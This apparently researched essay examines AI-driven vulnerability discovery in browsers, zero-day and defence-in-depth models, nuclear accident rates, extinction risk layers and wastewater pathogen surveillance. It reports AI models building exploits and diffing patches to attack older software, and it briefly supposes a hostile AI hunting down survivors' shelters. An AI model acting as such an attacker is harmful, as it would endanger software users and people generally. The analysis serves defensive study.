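Mozilla argues that attackers used to have the advantage because people could find flaws that machines missed. Fuzzers test some parts of the code well and others poorly. The best researchers can read the code and find what fuzzers miss, but there are few of them and the work is slow. An attacker could spend months of expert work on finding a single flaw, while the defender couldn't put that much effort into every part of the browser. If a model can find everything an expert can, both sides can find these flaws with little effort and the attacker loses this advantage.

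In support, the team reports that it has found no category or complexity of flaw that people can find but Mythos Preview can't. The team also hasn't seen a flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. It doesn't expect future models to discover entirely new kinds of flaw, because Firefox is built from modules that people can reason about.

The first observation doesn't show that the model finds every flaw, since it could find flaws in every category and still miss many in each. The second is weak evidence about future models. If Mythos Preview is about as good as the best human researchers, as the team believes, it would probably find few flaws that they couldn't.

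Mozilla is also more cautious than its slogan suggests. In May the team wrote that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden flaws. In a footnote to the original claim, Mozilla warns that people may no longer be able to understand software as AI takes on more of its development. Flaws could then become more complex at least as fast as models get better at finding them. The team therefore considers it essential that people can still understand critical software such as browsers and operating systems.

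Spring, who believes that undiscovered vulnerabilities are practically unlimited, points out that whether a behaviour is a vulnerability depends on a security policy, which may be unwritten and may change. For example, some servers that look up internet addresses are meant to answer anyone, but answering anyone is a vulnerability in a server meant only for a company's staff. The number of vulnerabilities can therefore rise without any change to the code. This matters less for a browser, because its most important rules, such as that a website must not take over the computer, hardly change.

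Josh Aas takes a position between the two in *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), published by the non-profit Internet Security Research Group. He thinks the number of vulnerabilities in a program is effectively finite, so each fix leaves one fewer. A project could in theory reach zero, but its developers probably couldn't know that it had.

### A model of zero-days

A zero-day is a vulnerability that an attacker knows and the defender does not. Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled how many of them an attacker can expect to have. Suppose that a program contains N flaws, and that each unit of effort finds one on average until none are left. The attacker invests A and the defender D. If the two search independently, the defender has also found any given flaw on the attacker's list with probability D/N, and has missed it with probability (N − D)/N. Multiplying the length of the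 attacker's list by the second probability gives the expected number of zero-days:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The "min" terms are there because nobody can find more than N flaws. For a program with ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Effort on each side | Share the defender has missed | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
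| 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

At first, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so the attacker gains zero-days as both sides search more. The number peaks when each side has found half of the flaws, then falls as the defender misses fewer of them. Anderson's example of Paddy, the attacker, and Brian, the defender, describes an early stage of the search. Out of a million bugs, Paddy finds one and Brian finds 10,000, so Paddy's bug has a 99% chance of being a zero-day.

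If one zero-day is enough for a successful attack, the defender is much less safe at the end of the curve, where both sides find nearly every flaw. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 99% of them. The attacker can still expect about ten zero-days (990 × 10/1,000). He has none only if both sides missed the same ten flaws, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 10^23. To reduce the expected number to 0.1, both sides would have to find 99.99% of the flaws.

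The defender does much better against a weaker attacker. If the defender finds 99% of the 1,000 flaws and the attacker finds only ten, the attacker has about a 10% chance of having at least one zero-day.

The defender's task is also easier if an attack needs several flaws. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 flaws allow an escape from the sandbox, and an attacker needs one of those plus one of the other 900. If the defender finds all 100, he blocks such attacks even if he misses some of the 900. But if he finds only 99, an equally capable attacker has a 99% chance of knowing the one the defender missed.

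### Do attackers and defenders find the same flaws?

The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that when a defender finds a flaw, an attacker is unlikely to have found it too. If he is right, defensive bug hunting would do little to reduce the number of zero-days, and more investment on both sides would strongly favour attackers. A 2017 RAND Corporation study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, supports his premise. It found that within a year outsiders had discovered only about 6% of the zero-days in a private collection. Garfinkel and Dafoe call it the most sophisticated analysis of rediscovery up to that time, but not a conclusive one.

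In their model, rediscovery is rare when the defender has found only a small share of the flaws (D/N). Finding 6% of the flaws eliminates only 6% of the attacker's zero-days, while finding 90% eliminates 90% of them. Rescorla's argument may therefore have been right for the search methods of his time but not for much more powerful ones.

AI could also make rediscovery more common by giving both sides similar tools. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that the flaws found by highly optimised tools might overlap more than those found by people, and showed that this would favour the defender. For example, suppose each side finds 500 of 1,000 flaws. If they search independently, the attacker can expect 250 zero-days. If 90% of the attacker's flaws are also on the defender's list, the attacker has 50. If the lists are identical, the attacker has none, even though the program still has 500 flaws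 that neither side has found.

A defender with the same tools as the attacker therefore doesn't need to find every flaw, only those the tools can find. But an attacker who gets a different or better tool may find some of the remaining 500.

The limited evidence suggests that leading AI tools don't all find the same flaws. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) discusses radare2, a program for analysing software that he maintains largely alone. Early in 2026 he fixed everything OpenAI's security tool had found. In October he received 372 more reports from Anthropic's scanner, and he spotted no false positives among them. The comparison isn't clean, because the second search came months later and he had used a newer model to write its instructions.

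Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that the Chrome security team adapted its harness so it could work with several models and use their different strengths.

### New flaws and rare flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe's basic model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. Real programs change constantly, and ISRG notes that even a security fix can introduce a vulnerability. Suppose that developers add b flaws a month and the defender finds and fixes a share f of those present each month. The total stops changing when these two effects cancel out:

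f × N = b, so N = b / f

If the program gains 20 new flaws a month and a monthly search finds 10% of all flaws, the number of flaws settles at 200. Doubling the share found to 20% would still leave 100. Checking new code before release would help more. If those checks caught 90% of new flaws, only two a month would get through, and the total would settle at 20 with the original search. In May, Mozilla planned to have AI models scan changes to Firefox as developers submit them.

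The number of fixes doesn't show whether the total number of flaws is falling, because it doesn't include the flaws that new code adds. But the age of some Firefox flaws is encouraging, because it suggests that some of the fixes in April were for a backlog that had built up over two decades. Engineers can't find those flaws again once they have fixed them.

The model also assumes that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last. But in 2020 Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk found that in fuzzing, finding linearly more flaws in the same time requires exponentially more computing power. This would happen if, for example, a program had 100 flaws that take about an hour of searching to find, 100 that take 10 hours, 100 that take 100 hours, and so on. The first 300 flaws would take about 100 hours to find, but the first 600 would take 100,000. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, diminishing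 returns don't change the overall pattern in their model. They can still make the last flaws impractical to find, and a defender who stops early stays in the part of the curve where an equally capable attacker has zero-days.

A new search method can avoid some of this effort, because flaws that one method rarely finds may be easy for another. A fuzzer is unlikely to build a table with 65,536 rows by chance, but someone who reads the code and notices the 16-bit limit knows what to try. Böhme and Falk's result concerns fuzzers, so the effort may grow at a different rate for AI searches. Some flaws will presumably still be much harder for AI models to find than others.

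A defender can also remove many flaws without finding them individually. Security researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering shared templates, called prototypes, in the browser's privileged main process. Mozilla's engineers froze these templates by default instead of fixing each case. They later saw in the harness's logs that the AI model had tried this route many times and failed. ISRG similarly expects developers to keep moving to programming languages such as Rust, which prevent whole classes of memory errors. But Mozilla says that it can't stop all other work to rewrite decades of code, and that Rust doesn't prevent every kind of flaw.

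### Discoveries since April

Firefox still had serious flaws after the April release. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a model for security research on 5 November 2026. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that the model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, all of which Mozilla rated as high severity. OpenAI also suggested fixes. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) adds that the model showed 30 known flaws to be more serious than people had thought. The number of serious flaws can therefore grow as attackers become more skilled, even if the code stays the same.

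The 81 new flaws show that fixing every flaw one model has found can leave others unfixed. The defects could still be finite, because no number of discoveries could disprove that claim unless it stated how many there were. If three equally thorough searches with the same model found 200, 50 and then 12 flaws, the decline would suggest that the model had little left to find, but a better model might still find hundreds more.

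Mozilla's claim would be easier to test if it predicted that each better model would find fewer serious flaws than the last. Mythos Preview found about 12 times as many flaws as Opus 4.6, which goes against this prediction, although the team had also expanded its search. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 flaws, fewer than half of the 180 that Mozilla rated high severity in April, which fits the prediction. But the models came from different companies, the searches may have differed in size, and the code had changed. A fairer test would run both models on the same old version of Firefox with the same computing budget and count the flaws that both found.

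The number of fixes can't show whether discovery is slowing either. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reports that Firefox 159, released in October, fixed 167 security flaws. For Firefox 150, three public advisories alone covered 316. But Firefox has had a faster release cycle since September, so there is less time to find flaws between versions.

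Counts of public vulnerability identifiers are an even less reliable measure. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that companies don't have to assign public identifiers to flaws they discover themselves. Mozilla used to group many such flaws under one identifier but now publishes a separate advisory for each memory error. Under the new practice, the three advisories in Firefox 150 could have become as many as 316 without any change in the browser's security.

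Other measures do not suggest that the work is running out. The journalist 何 (2026) reports in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* that security fixes now take up 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier. Chrome's developers fixed a record 429 flaws in June. Early in the year, Google used its Gemini model to find a flaw that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. An attacker who had already taken over a sandboxed process could use it to read files on the user's computer. OpenAI's researchers also used AI to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that, OpenAI reports, could be combined to escape one of its sandboxes.

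The models are also finding serious flaws. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that, in an analysis Google published in September, vulnerabilities discovered by AI were more likely than others to let an attacker run code on someone else's computer. This may be partly because defenders have good reason to search the most dangerous code first with these tools.

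ISRG's Aas guessed in July that well-resourced projects might eliminate up to 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026. That would leave 50 in a program that started with 1,000. An attacker who had independently found half of the original vulnerabilities could still expect to have 25 zero-days, but one who had found only ten would probably have none.

### From a fix to a protected user

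In the zero-day model, a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, according to Google, engineers still have to assess the flaw, fix it and release an update, and the user has to restart the browser.

AI has made discovery much faster, so these later steps now limit the defender more. More than 100 people contributed code to the Firefox fixes that Mozilla described in May. The maintainer of radare2, pancake, had to ask his employer for two weeks to work on the 372 reports he had received. He fixed about 200 in four days with the help of AI models, but found that the patches Anthropic had supplied often needed reworking. Some removed the symptom but not the cause, and others missed similar flaws in nearby code. Following up one report could reveal four more flaws, and his list eventually grew to about 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems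 that would need a broader redesign.

Releasing a fix also creates a danger, because an attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla has seen signs that the AI model GLM 5.3 can use Firefox fixes this way to attack older versions. AI models are quickly getting better at building attacks. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and developed working attacks for 948 of them. According to InternetUA, an earlier OpenAI model had managed 166 with the same research tools.

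The attacker's speed matters because users take time to install updates. Suppose that every three days, half of the users who still have the old version install the update. Human experts have typically needed about three weeks to turn a vulnerability into a working attack, according to the RAND study. By then, fewer than 1% of users would still be exposed, compared with 79% if an AI model did the same work in a day.

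Defenders can respond by shortening their delays. Braun and Kerschbaumer say that Firefox's faster releases bring security fixes to users sooner, and that Mozilla keeps its reports on fixed flaws private until most users have updated. Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, is optimistic that AI is letting his engineers fix flaws before attackers use them. But hurried updates can break software. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in November that the large number of flaws discovered by AI could lead to more crashes and outages if companies handle them badly.

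Many organisations install updates much more slowly than browser users. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls them "trailing-edge organizations" and cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. An attacker doesn't need a zero-day against a company that hasn't installed last month's fixes. Such companies have often escaped attack because skilled attackers were scarce and had more profitable targets, so spending little on security could make economic sense. AI weakens that protection by making each attack cheaper.

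Some software has nobody to fix it. ISRG expects most projects that lack the money, time or interest for a thorough AI search to become extremely vulnerable. Other projects can fix their own code but can't quickly update the copies people already use, or depend on components that someone else maintains. Cheaper AI searches would help the first group, but the others would also need a way to get the fixes to their users.

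## Reactors and computer networks protected by many imperfect layers

A company that can't fix every flaw in its software can still put several obstacles in an attacker's way. The attacker may have to steal a password, get past a firewall, gain extra permissions and avoid an alarm that watches for unusual activity. Engineers call this defence in depth. Because an attack has to get past every layer, the layers can be imperfect. If three layers each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all three will fail in one attempt out of a thousand, on average.

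With many layers, the defender no longer has to show that any single layer stops every attack. But he still has to show that two universal claims are true: that every route passes through the layers, and that nothing defeats them all at once.

### How many layers are enough?

Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculated how many layers a computer network would need if AI let attackers make huge numbers of different attempts. In the simplest model, which Lohn calls a blockade, each of n layers fails with probability p. A single attempt passes all of them with probability p^n. Putting p^n into the formula for repeated tries gives the chance L that at least one of N attempts succeeds:

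L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

For a million attempts against layers that each fail 10% of the time, the results are:

| Layers | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of a breach in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 1 in 1 million | 63% |
| 7 | 1 in 10 million | 9.5% |
| 8 | 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| 9 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% |

If the number of attempts grows tenfold, one more layer restores the old level of risk. Even weak layers add up quickly. In Lohn's example, ten layers that each fail 43% of the time keep the risk from five attackers at about 0.1%. By the same formula, 25 such layers would protect at least as well against a million attackers.

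This also weakens the argument that a defender must fail eventually because there is no time limit. With a million attempts a year, nine layers from the table give a 0.1% risk each year, which adds up to about 63% over a thousand years. If the defender adds an equally good layer every century, the yearly risk falls tenfold with each one, and the total risk stays below 11% forever. But the defender would have to keep finding new independent layers, and Lohn notes that additional defences can cost money, slow a network down and annoy its users.

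The formula assumes independent attempts, but today's worms and networks of hijacked computers mostly repeat one attack. Lohn worries that AI could make each attempt different.

The formula also assumes that every route has all the layers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) describes a breach as an "OR of ANDs", meaning that an attacker can use any one of several routes but has to pass every layer on it. If a company has nine layers on its main network and only two on a forgotten server, an attacker who finds the server has a 1 in 100 chance per attempt and is almost certain to get in after a thousand independent attempts.

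### Attackers who learn

In the blockade model, an attacker who fails must start again from the first layer, but a real attacker who has guessed a password can reuse it. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking the next layer, and a broken layer stays broken. Fifteen layers then take about 300 attempts on average. If each failure sent the attacker back to the first layer, they would take 20^15, or about 3 × 10^19. Extra layers only delay an attacker who can reuse what he has learned, so the defender has to catch him before he finishes.

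Lohn therefore adds a probability u that an attempt goes unnoticed. If the defender does notice, he removes the attacker and repairs every layer. An attacker fails (1 − p)/p times on average before breaking a layer, and Lohn uses this average as if it were the actual number every time. The chance that at least one of N attackers passes all n layers unseen is then:

L = 1 − (1 − u^(n(1 − p)/p))^N

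In Lohn's main example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers, each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking a layer, and the defender notices 5% of attempts. Each attacker fails 19 times per layer, or 285 times in total. The chance that all 285 failures go unnoticed is 0.95^285, about 1 in 2.2 million, so the risk that at least one of the 100,000 attackers gets through is 4.4%.

That figure is much too low if the number of attempts varies at random, as it would in practice. Suppose half of all attackers break a layer without failing and the other half fail 38 times, which also averages 19. The first half are never noticed, and 14% of the second half escape notice, so 57% get through, compared with 38% if everyone failed exactly 19 times. A short search helps lucky attackers more than a long one hurts unlucky ones, because the unlucky ones would probably be caught anyway.

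Lohn's paper doesn't make this correction, but the calculation is short. An attacker can break the layer at once, or fail unnoticed and then break it, or fail unnoticed twice and then break it, and so on. Adding up these chances gives the probability of passing one layer unseen:

p / (1 − (1 − p)u) = 0.05 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.513

An attacker's chance of passing all 15 layers is 0.513^15, or about 1 in 22,000. With 100,000 attackers, the chance that at least one gets through is about 99%, and the defender needs 22 layers to bring it below 5%.

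Lohn's main conclusion still holds, because the number of layers needed still grows slowly. A thousand times as many attackers would raise it from 22 to 33. But the correction changes which improvements help most. In Lohn's version, doubling any one of the number of layers, the attempts needed to break each layer or the detection rate cuts the risk from about 5% to roughly 1 in 100 million. When the number of attempts needed varies, doubling either the attempts or the detection rate leaves the risk at about 1%. Doubling the layers from 15 to 30 cuts it to about 0.02%, because an attacker who gets lucky at one hard layer is unlikely to get lucky at all 30.

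The number of layers needed also depends heavily on detection. If the defender noticed 10% of attempts, 14 layers would be enough, but if he noticed only 2.5%, he would need 38. *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer, 2026) argues that AI will probably favour defenders because it is good at detection and struggles with deception. Lohn had been more pessimistic in an opinion article a few months before his paper. The article warned that defence in depth could break down against adaptive attackers operating at scale, according to a summary by CSET, the Georgetown research centre where he works (*Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity*, 2025).

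The model assumes that attackers don't tell each other which layers they have broken, because defenders might be listening. This simplification favours defenders, since attackers who shared this information could each start where another had stopped. A second simplification favours attackers. The model ignores that a repair made after catching one attacker can shut out others who were using the same flaw.

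### One flaw behind every layer

All these calculations multiply the layers' chances of failure, which is correct only if the layers fail independently. Nine locks protect a building no better than one against someone with a master key that opens them all. Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" when a single event or flaw defeats several layers at once.

Suppose that a hidden flaw defeats every layer, that it is present with probability c, and that someone will find it if it is there. The blockade formula becomes:

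L = c + (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p^n)^N]

Adding layers shrinks only the second term. If c is 1%, the risk from a million attempts is 64% with six layers, 1.1% with nine and 1% with twenty. Beyond about nine layers, the defender would do better to look for the shared flaw than to add more.

Milder kinds of dependence are less serious. In *Defense in Depth*, Lohn (2019) supposes that each additional layer is f times as likely to fail as it would be if the layers were independent. If independent layers would each fail 10% of the time and f is 2, every layer after the first fails 20% of the time when the earlier ones have failed. The defender then needs 13 layers instead of nine to keep the risk from a million attempts at 0.1% or less, but he can still make the risk as small as he likes by adding more, which he can't do if the layers share a flaw.

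Testing the layers one at a time doesn't reveal c, because each lock can pass its own test even if one master key opens them all. Nuclear power offers better evidence, a long record of complete systems in use.

### What early studies expected of reactors

A nuclear reactor keeps its radioactive material behind several barriers in a row. The European Nuclear Society's *Safety barriers* lists the fuel itself, the metal tubes around it, the pressure vessel with its cooling system, and a gastight containment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies the same principle to staff and procedures as well as equipment, so that if one safeguard fails, another makes up for it. According to Nuclear Engineering International's summary of the IAEA scheme, operators first try to prevent anything unusual from happening, then to detect and control it, then to protect the reactor core. If that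 fails, they try to limit the accident and finally the harm from radiation, for example by evacuating people.

The barriers in a reactor aren't independent. Fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so a long loss of cooling can melt the fuel and its tubes. The resulting heat and pressure then threaten the vessel and the containment.

The first estimates of the risk of a reactor accident relied on expert opinion. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 report which estimated that an accident could kill 3,400 people if cooling, emergency cooling and containment all failed. The US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

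The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, traced how pump failures, valve failures and human errors could combine to cause an accident, and estimated the probability of each combination. Suppose that a pump and its backup each fail to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. But if a flood or a maintenance error also disables both one time in 1,000, the chance of losing both is about 11 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause.

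*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, an NRC report by Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), credits WASH-1400 with showing how much common-cause failures and human error matter. WASH-1400's overall estimate was about one core-damage accident in 20,000 reactor-years. Core damage is damage to the fuel severe enough that the radioactive material released could seriously harm the public if it escaped. But the estimate included no figures for earthquakes or for fires and floods inside the plant, which are among the events most likely to disable several safeguards together.

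Critics soon attacked the study. According to an NRC history, the study's summary presented the low probabilities with more confidence than the data justified. In 1977 the NRC set up an outside review, which concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. Even so, according to the *TMI-2 Reports Summary*, the reviewers called the study the most complete picture of accident probabilities then available. *WASH-1400* (1981), a comparison of the study's predictions with experience, cites an industry report that disputed the word "greatly".

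Later studies added what the first had left out, often after something had gone wrong. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, analysts developed detailed fire models. They began to study the risk during reactor shutdown after French researchers found in 1990 that it could be comparable to the risk at full power. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that risk studies typically don't quantify threats that nobody has thought of.

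### How often cores have been damaged

The observed accident rate depends on which accidents you count and whether you treat the three reactors damaged at Fukushima in 2011 as one accident or three. Siu and colleagues collect several estimates made after Fukushima, and Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* gives a later one.

| What counts | Accidents | Reactor-years per accident |
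|---|---|---|
| Core damage worldwide, including early and experimental reactors, with Fukushima as three | 11 | 1,300 |
| The same, without doubtful cases | 6 | 2,600 |
| Only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, each as one | 3 | about 5,000 |
| Core damage worldwide to the end of 2021, with Fukushima as one | 10 | 1,900 |
| US reactors of the type in use today | 1 | 3,840 |

Counting Fukushima as three makes sense for an average per reactor, since three cores were damaged. But the damage to all three had the same cause, so treating them as independent evidence makes the estimated rate look more certain than it is.

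Accidents have been more frequent by any of these counts than WASH-1400's estimate of one in 20,000 reactor-years. With about 450 reactors in the world, that rate would mean one accident every 44 years or so, while one in 1,900 would mean one about every four years. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If the lower rate had applied to all 14,400 reactor-years in the first count, the probability of three or more accidents would have been only about 4%.

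Siu and colleagues object that such averages treat all reactors as interchangeable. Plants differ in design, number of backup generators and exposure to earthquakes and floods, and operators have made many improvements after past accidents. More recent studies of individual US plants give estimates from about one accident in 250,000 reactor-years to one in 10,000, with an average again near one in 20,000. The US record doesn't contradict that average, because even at that rate the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years was about 17%.

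The objection is reasonable, but people can use it to dismiss any accident. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* reports that people in other countries commonly respond to an accident by saying that they don't build their reactors that way, that they don't operate them that way, or that they understand the science. The first reply was weak in the United States after Fukushima, because American companies ran reactors of the same general type. The worldwide rate is a poor estimate for any particular plant, but it is a good reason to check what that plant's risk study leaves out. Siu and colleagues accept this more limited use.

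Very costly accidents are rarer than core damage. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* estimates that, with 388 reactors in operation, there is a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. That corresponds to about one such accident per 34,000 to 84,000 reactor-years.

### One wave at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut off all outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The next layers worked as intended. Control rods shut down the three running reactors, and the available diesel generators started. The IAEA's *The Great East Japan Earthquake Expert Mission* (2011) reports that the first large tsunami wave reached the plant about 46 minutes later. The plant could withstand waves of up to 5.7 metres, but the largest were more than 14 metres high.

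The water disabled every significant source of power except one diesel generator, which served reactors 5 and 6. At reactors 1 to 4, the staff lost their instruments and controls and had to work in the dark, with damaged roads and poor communications. The three reactors that had been in operation overheated, their fuel was severely damaged, and a series of explosions followed. Radioactive material escaped, but the IAEA team credited the emergency response with preventing greater harm to people's health.

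If three reactors each had an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of core damage per year, all three would suffer it in the same year about once in 8 trillion years. That calculation did not apply at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where a single tsunami led to core damage in three reactors.

The IAEA describes the flooding as a cliff-edge effect. Electrical equipment works until the water reaches it and then fails at once, whereas many safeguards wear down gradually under stress. More generators in the same place wouldn't have helped. The one that survived was air-cooled and stood on higher ground. The IAEA therefore recommended equipment of different kinds in separate places, as well as spares.

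In 2008 the plant's operator calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, but by 2011 it had not built protection against one that high. A defender can know about a common cause of failure and still not act on it, and a formula that assumes independent layers leaves out that possibility.

### Layers against human extinction

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply the idea of layers to humanity as a whole. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and recover. An engineered virus, for example, would have to get past attempts to stop its makers, then past quarantines and treatments, and finally reach people on submarines and in isolated communities. For any particular threat:

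chance of extinction = chance of a catastrophe × chance that it becomes global × chance that it then kills everyone or prevents recovery

The second and third factors are conditional probabilities, each the chance that a layer fails given that the earlier layers have failed. Unlike p^n, the formula is therefore correct even if the layers are dependent. The conditional probabilities are hard to estimate because no catastrophe has ever tested all three layers.

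Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the total. Suppose they are 20%, 50% and 1%, so the chance of extinction is 0.1%. Reducing the last factor from 1% to 0.5% helps as much as reducing the first from 20% to 10%, although the change looks much smaller. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that defenders should ask which factor they can halve the most times with the money they have.

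The answer depends on the threat. A large asteroid would cause global damage almost immediately, so the second factor is close to 100% and hard to reduce. Money is better spent on finding and deflecting asteroids, or on food supplies that would last through years of failed harvests. A pandemic spreads in stages, so an early response can achieve much more.

If all three layers have a reasonable chance of working and the budget is large enough, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending on each, because the cheapest improvements to any one layer soon run out. Resilience also has an advantage against threats nobody has listed. A stocked shelter may protect people from a disease or a failed harvest even if its builders never thought of the cause.

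Common causes remain a problem. A war might not threaten extinction directly, but it could weaken all three layers by disrupting international cooperation, medical research and food supplies. If each layer normally failed 10% of the time and a war raised this to 30%, the chance of extinction from a given threat would rise from 0.1% to 2.7%. Measures in one layer can also harm another. For example, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that travel restrictions can slow the spread of a disease but also delay research on a treatment. They don't include such interactions in their analysis.

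An intelligent attacker could also be a common cause. A virus reaches a remote island only if someone carries it there, but a person or an AI that wanted to kill everyone could look for the island and the shelters. The layers that protect humanity from accidents and natural disasters may therefore be much less effective against an enemy who studies them.

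## Wastewater sequencing: detecting a pathogen that is on no list

Quarantines and treatments can stop an outbreak from becoming a pandemic only if someone notices it in time. Usually a doctor notices it after seeing several patients with unusual symptoms, and by then the disease may have spread widely. Sewage can provide an earlier signal, because infected people shed traces of many viruses whether or not they feel ill.

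### Tests for a named virus

Most wastewater monitoring uses PCR, a technique that copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure. PCR is very sensitive, but someone has to choose the virus in advance, and the test can fail if the chosen stretch changes.

*Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance* (Pray, Roguet et al., 2026) describes a case of this in Wisconsin in February 2026. The state's measles test picked up a single patient in an area of about 30,000 people, hours before health officials learned of the case. But it found nothing in eight samples from another city, although a measles patient was at home there the whole time. That patient's strain had a one-letter change in the stretch of genetic code that the test looks for. The change appeared in fewer than 2% of the available sequences of this type of measles when the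 developers designed the test, but in 75% of those from the following ten months. The developers released a corrected version in March.

A test can target several genetic sequences at once. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* reports that a common test for SARS-CoV-2, the COVID-19 virus, targeted three genes, and that in late 2020 laboratories in Britain noticed it often detected only two. The test still worked, but adding more targets doesn't help detect a virus that nobody thought to include.

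Metagenomic sequencing doesn't require a target. IFP explains that it breaks all the DNA and RNA in a sample into short fragments and sequences them, so the resulting "reads" include some from unexpected viruses. In Wisconsin, this method found five reads in the second city's sewage that perfectly matched the patient's virus.

### An alarm based on growth

Sewage and rivers are full of organisms that nobody has catalogued, so an unfamiliar sequence is not enough to raise an alarm. *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium, 2021) proposed looking for sequences that are becoming exponentially more common. This is a form of threat-agnostic monitoring, which means watching for a threat's effects or growth without a list of what it might be. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Computational threat detection* explains that a pathogen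 has to become very common in a population before it can seriously threaten it. A defender can therefore look for one property that all dangerous epidemics share, much as a proof about a program can exclude attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The proposed method works as follows:

1. Software cuts the reads into overlapping pieces of about 30 to 40 letters, called k-mers, and counts how common each piece is in every sample from a site.
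2. It looks for pieces whose share has begun to grow exponentially compared with earlier samples.
3. Pieces from the same virus grow together, so the software can group them and reconstruct part of the genome.
4. Scientists identify the organism and add its sequence to the list for more sensitive tests. They can then look for it at other sites, and in stored samples to find out when it arrived.

If infections double every three days, they grow about fivefold in a week, so 20 reads in one weekly sample become about 100 in the next and 500 in the one after, which is hard to miss. If infections double every 30 days, 100 reads become only about 118 a week later. Chance alone often changes counts of this size by about 15, and rain or a change in the laboratory can change them more.

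The consortium wrote in 2021 that an observatory of this kind could reliably detect any biological agent that spreads exponentially. There is still little evidence for this prediction. The software project *exp growth* found in 2022 that a standard statistical method worked well in easy simulated cases, but did not test realistic ones. The Nucleic Acid Observatory acknowledges that growth detection might be too insensitive or produce too many false alarms in wastewater. In October 2025 its working system still looked for known pathogens and signs of genetic engineering, according to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*.

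### The CASPER network

That system is part of CASPER, a coalition of American laboratories that sequence wastewater. The observatory began as a project at MIT and is now a team within the non-profit SecureBio, which renamed it SecureBio Detection in 2026. A sample goes through these steps:

1. Partners collect sewage from a treatment plant, usually once a week.
2. A laboratory processes the sample in a way that favours viruses and extracts the genetic material.
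3. A sequencing machine reads about a billion pairs of fragments.
4. Software flags reads that match pathogens of concern or show signs of engineering.
5. AI models sort out the clear-cut cases, which has cut the work for human reviewers by about 80%. Specialists examine the rest.
6. If a finding holds up, the partners notify the local health department.

*Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples that the network collected between December 2023 and December 2025 from 27 sites in nine states. The sites serve 13 million people, or about 4% of the US population. The amounts of SARS-CoV-2 and influenza A in the data rose and fell in line with other wastewater tests and clinical records. In February 2026, a partner laboratory's website reported weekly sampling at 30 sites in 11 states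 (Lungfish, 2026).

The network's first detection of wild measles came from a single infected person in an area of more than a million people near Chicago. However, the sample dated from 14 September 2025 and was not analysed until 3 October, 19 days later, CIDRAP reports. By March 2026 the network had detected measles 21 times and had once gone from sample to notification in seven days, according to SecureBio (2026), which hopes to reach five days and eventually three. SecureBio points out that these detections don't show how sensitive the method is, because nobody has counted the measles cases the network missed.

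### How many people are infected before detection?

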